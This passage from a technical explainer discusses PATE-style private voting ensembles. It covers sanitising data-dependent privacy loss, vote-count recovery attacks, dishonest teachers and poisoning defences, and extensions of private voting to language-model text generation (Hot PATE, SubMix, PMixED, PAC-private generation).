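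3. Compare the noise-free vote with one model trained on all the private data. A large shortfall means that splitting the data has weakened the teachers too much.
4. Find the wrong votes with a flip probability below 1%, and check which class won. If the same wrong class keeps winning, look for mislabelled records or two classes that the teachers can't tell apart.
5. Average the flip probability. If it is much higher for one group, that group needs wider margins, and soft labels may help.
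6. Work out the share of inputs that would pass the check for agreement, and compare the group's share of the labels with its share of the public inputs.
7. Compare the finished student with the noise-free vote. A student that is much less accurate for one group has probably received too few labels from it.

These comparisons are reliable only if each group has enough test inputs. The standard error of an accuracy can reach 5 percentage points with 100 inputs, the number of 8s that Uniyal and colleagues had for testing on MNIST, and 2.5 points with 400.

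The owner should keep the results private. Changing one training record changes only one teacher, but that teacher could decide many close votes at once, so the accuracy of a noise-free vote can shift much more than an ordinary count does. Adding a little noise would not make that accuracy safe to publish. Testing on labelled public data, where it exists for every group, doesn't remove this problem, because the teachers' votes still depend on the private records.

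## Checking what the privacy guarantee leaves exposed

The owner computes the data-dependent ε from private votes, so publishing it can leak information, just as publishing the accuracy of a noise-free vote can. Suppose an observer knows every record in the hospital network except Jane Smith's diagnosis. In principle, the observer could retrain the teachers with each possible diagnosis, compute the total ε each time, and see which total matches the published one.

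### Publishing ε safely

Adding noise to the Rényi total before publishing it is difficult because the noise has to cover the most that one record can change the total. Changing one record can change a teacher's vote on every input, so the possible changes add up over all the labels. In the 2018 MNIST run, Papernot and colleagues expected 283 labels at σ = 40 and worked at order 14. One record could in theory shift the Rényi total for those labels by about 2.5, while the actual total for labels and checks was 1.18. Noise large enough to hide that shift would make the published figure meaningless.

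Most of the real votes had wide margins, so one record could move the real total far less than that. The largest change that one record can cause in a particular dataset is its local sensitivity. Scaling the noise to local sensitivity isn't safe, because the size of the noise would then reveal how close the votes were. Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids this by also looking at datasets further away:

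S = max over d of [ e^(−βd) · (largest local sensitivity among datasets d records away) ].

A dataset with dangerously close votes still counts, but its weight falls with its distance from the real one. As a result, S changes by a factor of at most e^β when one record changes, or about 3% at the β of 0.0329 that the team used for MNIST. The owner then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation S·σ_SS to the total, choosing σ_SS to balance accuracy against privacy. Releasing the noisy total adds some privacy loss.

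| Dataset | ε before sanitising | ε including the cost of publishing it | Standard deviation of the added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 |
| Adult | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 |
| Glyph, confident | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 |
| Glyph, interactive | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 |

The second column gives expected values, so it differs slightly from the totals for the 2018 students, with a larger gap for Adult (1.68 against 1.90). The MNIST figure of 2.52 is the sum of 1.18 for the labels and checks, 0.52 for publishing the total, and 0.82 for δ. The δ term is ln(1/δ) divided by 14, but the paper's conversion theorem divides by λ − 1, which is 13. Using 13 adds about 0.06 to both MNIST figures.

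Sanitising the data-dependent ε for publication cancels much of the reduction it gives when there are few labels. For the MNIST run, the data-independent ε is about 3.2. The data-dependent analysis lowers it by about 1.2, and sanitising adds back 0.5. On SVHN, with over 3,000 labels, the data-independent ε is about 13 and the sanitised one is 5.45.

The published number is a noisy estimate, so it comes out below the true total about half the time. It also doesn't change what the owner can promise. Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Generalized PTR*, point out that publishing a low ε for one dataset does not improve the formal guarantee, which has to hold for every dataset. Their solution extends an older method called propose-test-release:

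1. Fix a cap on ε in advance.
2. Compute a noisy upper bound on the data-dependent ε, high enough that it falls below the true value with a probability of at most δ′.
3. Release the student only if the upper bound is below the cap. Otherwise release nothing.

If the true ε is above the cap, the test wrongly passes with probability at most δ′. If the true ε is below the cap, the privacy loss is also below the cap. The total ε is therefore the cap plus the test's own ε for any dataset.

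A rough estimate from the 2018 figures suggests that the test helps only in long runs, because a safe upper bound needs a margin of more than four standard deviations of noise. For the MNIST run, a cap set so that the test passes half the time gives a total ε above 4, worse than the data-independent 3.2. For SVHN, the total would be about 7 instead of 13.

Tuning adds to the privacy loss, but the 2018 totals leave out the grid search that set the threshold and the noise scales. The team also chose some of the constants for smooth sensitivity with a full view of the data, and calls the results somewhat optimistic. Redberg and colleagues build on a method that makes tuning private by trying a random number of settings and publishing only the best result. If each run satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, the published result satisfies 3ε-differential privacy, however many settings there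 are.

The rule requires the same ε for every setting, which a cap provides. If δ is positive, each run also needs a δ far smaller than the final one. For ten settings and a final δ of 10⁻⁵, the δ per run is about 10⁻¹⁷. Fixing the settings beforehand uses less of the privacy budget. Papernot and colleagues suggest β = 0.4/λ and a σ_SS between 2 and 4 times √((λ + 1)/ε). For a target ε of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives β ≈ 0.03 and a σ_SS between about 5 and 10.

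A privacy guarantee can fail in code even when its formulas are correct. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* describes a flaw in the standard way of drawing Laplace noise on a computer. Rounding leaves gaps between the possible values, and an observer can exploit them after a few queries. The flaw matters most when the owner publishes a noisy number, such as a vote count or a sanitised ε, rather than a label.

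### A shortcut that removes the noise

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) claim in *Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity* that their method keeps privacy loss close to zero for any number of labels. Their "immutable noisy ArgMax" finds the leading class, adds a huge constant c to its vote count, and then adds noise. In their experiments, c is 10¹⁰⁰ and the noise scale is 10¹⁰. They label all 9,000 of the MNIST student's images and report ε ≈ 0.

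Noise of that scale never closes a gap of 10¹⁰⁰ votes, so the method always returns the class that would have won without noise. The reported MNIST results fit this, with 94.33% of the labels correct, compared with 94.37% for the noise-free vote and 93.02% for the ordinary noisy vote.

The privacy claim depends on how much one record can change the boosted counts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is c + 1 in general, because a changed vote can move the boost to another class. Noise calibrated to that sensitivity would cancel the boost. With γ = 0.05, the noise scale would be 20 times c, and a rival would overtake the leader 49% of the time, as if the leader were always ahead by one vote.

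To avoid this, they use a sensitivity of 1, which they justify only for inputs where the leader is more than three votes ahead. Their argument needs a lead of more than four. One changed vote can cut a lead of four to two, and a second can produce a tie, so a neighbouring dataset can already fail their condition.

The calculation fails even when the winning label has a wide lead. The definition of smooth sensitivity it uses covers only datasets one record away, whereas the correct definition covers datasets at every distance. Suppose all 250 teachers agree. Changing about 125 votes produces a tie, where the sensitivity is about 10¹⁰⁰. At β = 0.0329, the weight e^(−βd) is about 0.016 at that distance, so the smooth sensitivity is still about 10⁹⁸.

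In a near tie such as scan B, the boosted vote exposes Jane's record as much as a vote without noise would, because changing her record would almost certainly change the label.

Sun and colleagues also report ε ≈ 0 for a five-teacher ensemble whose student reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST. With five teachers, only a unanimous result gives a lead of more than three votes. In a 3–2 vote, any one of the three majority teachers can change the label.

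Releasing the exact winner can be private if a noisy test first confirms that the lead is wide, as in the stability method of Bassily and colleagues. The original propose-test-release counts the records that would have to change before the answer becomes unstable, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and releases the answer only if the total exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that threshold is 115 changed votes, or a lead of about 230. At ε = 1 and the same δ, it is a lead of about 23.

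### Estimating the vote counts from repeated answers

The student normally receives one label per input. If the owner instead runs the noisy vote as a service, a user can submit the same input many times. The teachers vote the same way each time, but the noise is new, so the answers vary. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, use this variation to recover the vote counts:

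1. Submit one input repeatedly and record how often each class wins.
2. Guess a set of vote counts and calculate how often each class should win. For class k, this is the chance that its noisy count takes some value and every other noisy count falls below it, added up over all values.
3. Adjust the guess by gradient descent until the calculated frequencies match the recorded ones.
4. Add the same number to every count so that they sum to the number of teachers. Only the differences between counts affect the answers.

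Suppose 250 teachers split 150 to 100 between two classes and σ = 40. The leading class wins about 81% of the time. From 1,000 answers to the same query, an observer can estimate the 50-vote lead to within about 2.6 votes (one standard error), and from 100 answers to within about 8.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 15 sets of vote counts from MNIST and 15 from SVHN. Within the 2018 privacy budgets (ε = 1.97 and 4.96), it misplaced an average of 11% of the votes for MNIST and 5% for SVHN. With 10,000 answers per input, the error was often as low as 3%.

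More noise often helped the attacker. When all 250 teachers agree and σ = 40, a given rival class outscores their choice about five times in a million, so it will probably not appear in 10,000 answers. At σ = 100 it does so about 4% of the time, which is often enough for the attacker to estimate the vote gap. The attacker's error rises again at σ = 400, where all the classes win almost equally often.

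This leak is compatible with differential privacy, which limits what the answers reveal about any one training record. One record can change only one vote, and an estimate that is off by several votes hides that change. The data-independent bound already accounts for the leak because it also covers publishing all the noisy counts. Averaging 1,000 sets of noisy counts at σ = 40 would leave an error of about 1.3 votes per count, and the data-independent ε for 1,000 answers is about 6.

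However, the counts can reveal something about the person the input describes, who may not be in the training data. Wang and colleagues removed the education columns from the Adult dataset, trained 250 random forests to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and tried to identify people with a PhD, who make up about 1% of the dataset. Teachers train on few such people and tend to disagree about them, so the attack guessed "PhD" whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed.

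On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of the people the attack picked out had one, so it picks out PhD holders three times as often as other people. In a population where only 1% have a PhD, just 3% of those it picked out would have one. This is weak evidence about any individual, although Wang and colleagues expect better attacks to reveal more.

The surest defence is the one PATE already uses, which is to label each public input once, publish the student and shut down the teachers. Defences for an open service are weaker:

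- **Repeating the first answer.** The owner can store each answer and return it whenever the same input comes back. An attacker can evade this by changing the input slightly. It also fails if the service can't see the queries because they are encrypted.
- **Limiting similar queries.** The owner can group inputs that are close to each other and limit the number of answers per group. In a thesis that extends the attack, also titled *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, 2024), Wang expects attackers to respond with inputs that look different but get the same votes. The thesis did not test this defence.
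- **Lowering the privacy budget.** This cuts the number of answers, but the inputs that cost least are not the safest. In the experiments, cheaper attacks were often slightly more accurate.
- **Training teachers that work equally well for all groups.** The counts then reveal less about group membership, but no known method achieves this reliably.

Refusing to answer when the teachers disagree doesn't help either, because the refusals reveal information. With the 2018 MNIST settings, a unanimous vote passes the agreement check about twice as often as an even split, so repeating the query a few hundred times is enough to tell them apart.

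Wang also proposes using the vote counts to find out whether a given record was in the training data. In PATE only one teacher could have seen that record, so its presence changes at most one vote, and the privacy guarantee covers a change of that size.

### Dishonest teachers and poisoned data

When separate organisations train the teachers, some of them may vote dishonestly. Each switched vote cuts the lead by two, so without noise an attacker has to control at least half as many teachers as there are votes in the lead. If "healthy" leads by 150 votes, 75 dishonest teachers can force a tie and 76 can change the label.

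The same argument protects against poisoned data, meaning training records that an attacker has planted or altered. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used it to build a certified defence, which proves for each input that up to a certain number of poisoned records cannot change its label. They split the training set into k parts, train one classifier on each, and take a majority vote without noise. That number is half the vote margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

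The proof requires each planted record to affect only one classifier. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each record to a part of the training data with a hash, a fixed formula applied to the record's content, so a new record doesn't move the others. They also make training deterministic. Inserting or deleting a record counts as one change. Altering a record counts as two, because its new content may put it in a different part.

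For at least half of the test images, the certificates covered more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, nine on CIFAR-10 and 20 on a 43-class set of German traffic signs. A certificate of 500 needs a lead of about 1,000 votes, and therefore at least about that many classifiers, so each MNIST classifier trained on at most about 60 of the 60,000 images. If the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can also learn from all the images without their labels. The certificates then rise to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

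*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to backdoors, where a hidden pattern in the input triggers the wrong label, provided the pattern has no effect without poisoned training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition-and-vote defences are within a constant factor of the best possible if its unproven conjecture holds.

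*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by reusing each record in several classifiers. If PATE did the same, one person's record could change several votes, and the owner would need more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

PATE's noise makes the sharp limit gradual. The table starts with 250 teachers split 200–50 between two classes, with Laplace noise of scale 20.

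| Dishonest teachers | Remaining lead | Wrong label without noise | Wrong label with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | Never | 0.13% |
| 25 | 100 | Never | 1.2% |
| 50 | 50 | Never | 9.2% |
| 70 | 10 | Never | 38% |
| 80 | −10 | Always | 62% |

Noise slightly improves a small coalition's chance of changing the label when the vote margin is wide, but makes the label harder to change when the margin is narrow. Two dishonest teachers can reverse a 126–124 vote without noise, but with noise they only raise the chance of the other label from 47.5% to 52.5%. Differential privacy limits the effect at any margin. At ε = 0.1 per label, k dishonest teachers can multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^(0.1k), which is about 12 for 25 teachers. The increase in the table is about ninefold.

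Even if those 25 teachers don't change any labels, they raise the label's data-dependent privacy loss about ninefold and can make more inputs fail the agreement check. The student learns from all its labels, so without noise, a coalition of teachers is certain to leave the student unchanged only if it is smaller than half the narrowest vote margin.

Dishonest teachers don't weaken the privacy guarantee for honest teachers' records, which holds even if the attacker knows all the other votes. But the party that counts the votes must be honest and add the noise. Dishonest teachers can still learn more about how the honest teachers voted, because they can subtract their own votes from an estimate of the vote counts. Wang states in the thesis abstract that the counting attack becomes much stronger as the attacker controls more teachers, but the evaluation chapter has no experiment that tests this.

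### One person, one teacher

The guarantee covers a change to a single record, so it protects a person only if all of that person's records go to the same teacher. If Jane Smith has five scans and the network splits its data scan by scan among 100 teachers, the scans reach five different teachers about 90% of the time. A change to all her records can then move five votes instead of one.

With Gaussian noise, the Rényi privacy loss grows with the square of the number of votes one person can change. The table gives the data-independent ε for 100 labels at σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

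| Teachers holding the person's records | ε for that person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 |

The owner can keep a person's records together by using a hash of the patient number to assign them to parts. Hashing each record's content, as Deep Partition Aggregation does, would be a mistake here because two scans of the same patient usually have different hashes. Correcting one diagnosis could also move a scan to another part, which would change two teachers.

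If each hospital trains one teacher, a patient treated at two hospitals can influence two votes. The hospitals can either match their patient lists or state the weaker guarantee. Relatives are harder to deal with. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* warns that the guarantee can degrade when records are correlated, and a hereditary disease in Jane's family may show up in records held by several teachers.

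Splitting the data correctly also doesn't limit a patient's influence to one teacher if an earlier step has already combined the patients' records. If the network trains a shared feature extractor on all the private scans, or rescales every scan by an average over all patients, each teacher depends on Jane's record and changing it could alter all 100 votes. The owner has to carry out such steps separately within each teacher's part of the data, use public data for them, or make them differentially private and add their privacy loss to the total.

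## Voting on generated text

A wide margin depends on the teachers choosing the same answer. A classification task usually has only one correct answer, but text often has many acceptable continuations. After "The patient should", a medical note could continue with "rest", "drink" or "return", so even teachers that have all learned the task well split their votes.

A language model writes text one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. PATE can hold a vote at each position. Every teacher draws a token, and the owner adds noise to the vote counts and appends the winning token to the text, which all the teachers then continue.

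If r continuations are equally good, n teachers give each of them about n/r votes. With 250 teachers and ten good continuations, each gets about 25 votes, and the leader is ahead only by chance. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 40 to the vote counts then makes the winner almost random.

The size of the vocabulary causes a second problem. GPT-2, an older language model, has 50,257 tokens, and each one gets its own noise draw. The largest of that many Gaussian draws is typically more than four times σ, or about 170 votes at σ = 40. By the flip formula, even a unanimous vote of 250 teachers could lose up to a quarter of the time. This problem is easier to fix, because the owner can use a public model to pick a short list of candidate tokens without revealing anything about the private data.

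Votes with a clear winner also lose some of the variety in the teachers' output. Suppose 1,000 teachers all give one continuation a probability of 40% and another 20%, and each teacher samples its vote from these probabilities. The first continuation gets about 400 votes and the second about 200, so the noisy vote returns the first almost every time. The second should appear in a fifth of the texts but hardly ever does, so a student trained on those texts learns only the most common phrasing.

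### Sampling with shared randomness

Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, start from the fact that much of this disagreement has nothing to do with the data. Two teachers with identical distributions still pick different tokens if each draws its own random numbers. *Hot PATE*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the teachers share them:

1. Draw one random number u_j for every token j from an exponential distribution with mean 1. All the teachers use the same numbers.
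2. Each teacher divides its probability for each token by that token's number, and votes for the token with the largest result, argmax_j p_j/u_j.
3. Count the votes and apply a private voting rule, such as the noisy vote.
4. Add the winning token to the text and repeat with new numbers.

Each teacher, taken alone, still picks token j with the probability p_j that it assigns to that token. The ratio u_j/p_j behaves like a waiting time that ends at rate p_j, and token j's wait ends first with probability p_j. Each teacher's outputs therefore stay as varied as before, but teachers with the same distribution now always pick the same token.

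The privacy analysis also stays the same, because one record can still change only one vote. The random numbers do not depend on the private data, and each teacher's vote depends only on those numbers and its own records.

Suppose two teachers continue "The patient should", and only three tokens are possible. Teacher 1 gives "rest" 50%, "drink" 30% and "return" 20%. Teacher 2 gives the same tokens 40%, 40% and 20%. The table shows three possible draws of the shared numbers.

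| Shared numbers (rest, drink, return) | Teacher 1's ratios | Teacher 2's ratios | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.50, 0.43, 0.22 | 2.00, 0.57, 0.22 | rest, rest |
| 0.9, 0.3, 1.2 | 0.56, 1.00, 0.17 | 0.44, 1.33, 0.17 | drink, drink |
| 1.0, 0.8, 2.0 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | rest, drink |

Over many draws, the teachers agree far more often than they would with separate random numbers.

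| Token | Both pick it, separate numbers | Both pick it, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|
| rest | 20% | 40% |
| drink | 12% | 30% |
| return | 4% | 18% |
| Any of the three | 36% | 88% |

The shared-number column comes from the probability that both teachers pick token j, which is 1 / Σ_i max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j) for distributions p and q. Cohen and colleagues give the total probability that they agree as (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Here TV is 0.1, so the formula gives 82%, which is only a lower bound for the sampling rule in step 2.

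Suppose that 125 teachers resemble teacher 1 and another 125 resemble teacher 2. With separate random numbers, "rest" leads "drink" by about 25 votes, and noise with σ = 40 reverses that a third of the time. With shared random numbers, the vote is unanimous in 88% of draws, and the noise then almost never changes the winner. The unanimous token varies from draw to draw, so all three continuations still appear. In the other 12% of draws, the teachers split 125 to 125, which makes the query hard.

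Sharing random numbers also separates common knowledge from private details. Suppose all 1,000 teachers give an ordinary phrase a probability of 1%, while ten teachers are certain of a particular patient's name. If each teacher draws its own random numbers, the phrase and the name both get about ten votes, and no rule based only on the counts can tell them apart. If the teachers have similar distributions and share their random numbers, the phrase gets most of the votes in about 1% of draws, while the name never gets more than ten.

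The voting rule depends on how the owner has split the data among the teachers. If every teacher holds a random sample, Cohen and colleagues release the token that wins the noisy vote only when its count clearly exceeds half the number of teachers. If each teacher holds one person's data, Cohen and colleagues choose at random among the tokens with enough votes. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per token, this second rule can release a token that about 46 teachers support, however many teachers there are in total.

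Some votes should fail. If the text requires a patient number, every teacher has a different one and no token gets enough support. The owner can then retry with new random numbers, fill the gap with a public model, or reword the prompt.

Cohen and colleagues describe three earlier adaptations of PATE to text that narrowed the range of outputs. Tian and colleagues (2022) averaged the teachers' distributions and kept only the top k tokens. Tang and colleagues (2024) replaced each teacher's distribution with equal probabilities for its k most likely tokens. Wu and colleagues (2023) grouped answers with the same meaning, which helps when teachers differ only in wording but not when several different answers are valid.

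### Experiments with examples in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested shared sampling with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. Every teacher was the same public model with different private examples in its prompt, so adding a teacher required no training.

In the first experiment, 512 teachers each received ten instructions from Dolly 15K, a public set of chatbot requests used in place of private data. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was prompted to write another instruction of the same kind. At each of several points in the text, the team drew 1,000 sets of votes with shared numbers and 1,000 with separate ones.

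| Share of the 512 teachers | Separate numbers | Shared numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the top token, varied continuations | Often below 20% | 60% or more |
| Best result in ten tries | Hardly higher | Above 90% |
| Margin over the runner-up | Often very small | Above 40% |

One of the test points was the opening "What does the word 'ch", which thousands of words could complete. When the teachers used separate random numbers, no token there ever got more than about 17% of the votes. The conference slides use the same opening in an example where one private instruction asks about the invented word "chichumacha". The system may write "ch" and continue with a common word, but it must not reproduce "chichumacha".

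The second experiment used a made-up fact that the model could not have learned in training. Each of 10,000 prompts listed the numbers that a named person on "planet Z" eats for breakfast. Every list contained the same 20 or 100 three-digit numbers, plus one private number of its own. The model had to name one edible number. With 100 shared numbers and separate sampling, the top token got only about 3% of the votes. With shared sampling, most draws had a token with more than 25%. The owner could set a threshold of 2,000 votes per token and still transfer a fifth of all votes, whereas separate sampling required lowering the threshold to 250.

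These experiments measured vote counts at single positions, with a minimum count as a stand-in for the noise, and did not generate complete texts under a stated ε. The teachers also shared one pretrained model, which would produce many common phrases without any private examples, so part of the agreement comes from that model rather than the private data.

### Every token is a new vote

Teachers vote once per label to train a student classifier, but when generating text, they vote on every token. At σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the data-independent ε is 1.76 for 100 labels and 4.1 for a single 500-token passage. To release 10,000 tokens at an ε of 1.76, the owner would have to raise σ to 400 and use ten times as many teachers to keep the tokens as reliable.

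Wide margins can reduce this growth if the accounting charges mainly for hard queries. Cohen and colleagues apply the stability method of Bassily and colleagues to their votes. If every margin is at least 40% of the teachers, generating m tokens at a total privacy loss of (ε, δ) requires

n ≥ (32√2 / 0.4ε) · ln(4m/δ) · √(ln(2/δ)).

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 7,800 teachers for 1,000 tokens and 10,600 for a million, so a text a thousand times longer needs only about a third more teachers. But the formula assumes that no margin falls below 40%, and the example with "rest" and "drink" shows how quickly small differences between teachers break that assumption.

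A more cautious estimate in the same paper uses the target-charging method of Cohen and Lyu and accounts for close votes. At a total ε of 1 and a per-vote δ of 10⁻⁸, it guarantees about 140 released tokens with 1,000 teachers and 14,000 with 10,000. Votes that return no token use almost none of the privacy budget.

The owner can also hold votes on complete texts instead of tokens. In private evolution, a method that Lin, Xie and their colleagues published in 2024, a public model writes a set of candidate texts. Each private record counts as a vote for the candidate most like it, and the public model writes variations on the candidates that do well in a noisy count. The privacy loss depends on the number of rounds of voting, not the length of the texts. Cohen and colleagues point out that the method can't pass on details the public model couldn't guess, such as the extension numbers of a company's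 departments.

Whichever method the owner uses, ε stops growing once the text is finished, as it does with a student's labels.

### Mixing private models with a public one

Two other methods serve next-token predictions directly and rely on the randomness of sampling instead of adding noise. *Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits the private users into groups and each group into halves. For each half, it fine-tunes a public language model, which means continuing the model's training on that half's private text. If the two models give similar predictions, neither has memorised the passage, and the system relies on them. If the predictions differ, it gives more weight to the public model.

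Over 1,024 tokens at ε = 2, SubMix kept nearly 75% of the perplexity improvement that ordinary fine-tuning gives GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. This ε uses a relaxed definition of privacy, "operational privacy", which compares the actual dataset with and without one group instead of covering every possible dataset. Sensitive questions can exhaust the privacy budget early, after which only the public model may answer.

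PMixED, from Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, satisfies the standard definition. It fine-tunes one model on each of N separate parts of the data and produces each token as follows:

1. Select each private model with a fixed probability q.
2. Mix each selected model's distribution with the public model's, giving the private model the largest weight λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public distribution.
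3. Average the mixtures and draw a token from the result. If the first step selected no model, draw from the public model.

If a private model gives a token a probability of 41%, the public model gives it 1%, and the private model's weight λ is 0.1, the mixture gives it 5%. At ε = 8, PMixED outperformed noisy gradient training (DP-SGD) on two large text datasets.

PMixED divides its privacy budget evenly across T tokens, according to a proof reprinted in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024). A longer output therefore requires a smaller λ or a smaller q at every token, which moves the text closer to what the public model would have written. Flemings and colleagues chose a fixed split because a total privacy loss that depends on the data can itself leak information. AdaPMixED, the 2024 paper's own method, has this drawback.

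### Noise that follows the disagreement

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, from September 2026, sets the noise at each token by how much the models actually disagree. Its private data consisted of 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted test strings. The authors formed 128 overlapping subsets and put each record in exactly 64 of them. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on each subset and chose one subset at random as the "real" one. The system keeps that choice secret and generates each token in five steps:

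1. The public model lists its 200 likeliest tokens.
2. All 128 models vote for a token on the list, using shared random numbers in the same way as Hot PATE.
3. The system measures the spread of the votes and calculates the noise that keeps the expected leakage about the secret choice below a fixed budget b.
4. It adds the noise to the vote of the secretly chosen model and releases the token with the highest result among those that received a vote.
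5. It updates the probability that an observer could now assign to each subset and uses these probabilities for the next token.

If all 128 models agree on a token, it reveals nothing about which subset is real, so it needs no noise. All 128 agreed at 83.4% of the 65,053 positions checked, when each model voted for its most likely token.

At the other positions, the noise is so large that at b = 2⁻¹⁶ the released token is nearly a random pick from the tokens that received at least one vote. If 127 models vote for one token and a single model votes for another, the calibration formula implies that the token with one vote wins the first release about 49% of the time. In PATE with 128 teachers and σ = 40, it would win about 1% of the time.

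This randomness barely reduced accuracy, measured as the share of positions where the system produces the next token of a real text. Where the models disagreed, accuracy fell only from 14.7% without noise to 14.0% with the strongest noise. At 70% of those positions no model voted for the correct token, so noise could not lower accuracy there. At the rest, the majority was right only about half the time, and a random pick corrected a wrong majority almost as often as it replaced a correct one with a wrong token. Noise would do more harm to an accurate classifier, because its majority is usually right.

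### The comparison with PMixED

The authors compared their method with their own implementation of PMixED. They report headroom, the share of a method's possible gain over the public model that survives the privacy protection:

headroom = (private accuracy − public accuracy) / (accuracy without privacy − public accuracy).

Both methods had the same limit on membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker could be right at most 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. For PMixED, the 73.1% limit corresponds to ε ≈ 1. The last two columns show a generous and a strict way of converting PMixED's ε into its internal budget.

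| Tokens released | PAC-private method | PMixED, generous | PMixED, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

At a million tokens, PMixED did best when q was so small that the public model alone answered at least 85% of queries. PMixED was at some disadvantage in this comparison because the small dataset limited it to 32 private models, compared with 80 in the original PMixED paper. The study covers one dataset and one small language model.

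The 98% figure also uses a lenient baseline, the same 128-model system without noise, in which each model learned from only half the data. A stricter baseline is a single model fine-tuned on all the data. The method kept 84% of that model's gain when it sampled tokens and 74% when each model voted for its most likely token.

Generating each token with 128 models took about five times as long as with one. The noise calculation accounted for less than 1% of that time.

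### What the PAC guarantee leaves out

PAC privacy limits average information leakage and is not differential privacy. With a budget of b nats per token, T tokens reveal at most bT nats about which subset is real. At b = 2⁻³², a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 nats, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%. But this bound is an average over the random choice of subset and all possible outputs. Naming the subset outright would reveal ln 128, or 4.85 nats, so the bound alone would allow a system to do so in about one run in 21,000.

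Differential privacy compares the output with what it would have been without a given record. PAC privacy assumes that the attacker already knows all the records and all 128 models. It hides only which half of the records the chosen model was trained on. Jane Smith's record would affect 64 of the models, and therefore which tokens can win, even if the chosen model was not trained on it.

The system can therefore still output a memorised string. The models did not memorise the planted strings in ordinary training, so the researchers forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a string to vote for its secret token. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, the system released that token about half the time, whether or not the chosen model had the string in its data. An attacker learned nothing about membership but still saw the secret token. Strings made of unusual tokens never appeared, because the public model's list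 of 200 blocked them.

Low measured leakage can also be a sign of bad text. When each model voted for its most likely token, 256-token passages fell into repetitive loops, and the share of unanimous votes rose to 96%. Ordinary GPT-2 loops in the same way, and models repeating the same phrase tend to vote for the same next token. Sampling with shared random numbers reduced repetition to the level of human text. Anyone who reports wide margins on generated text should therefore check the text for repetition.
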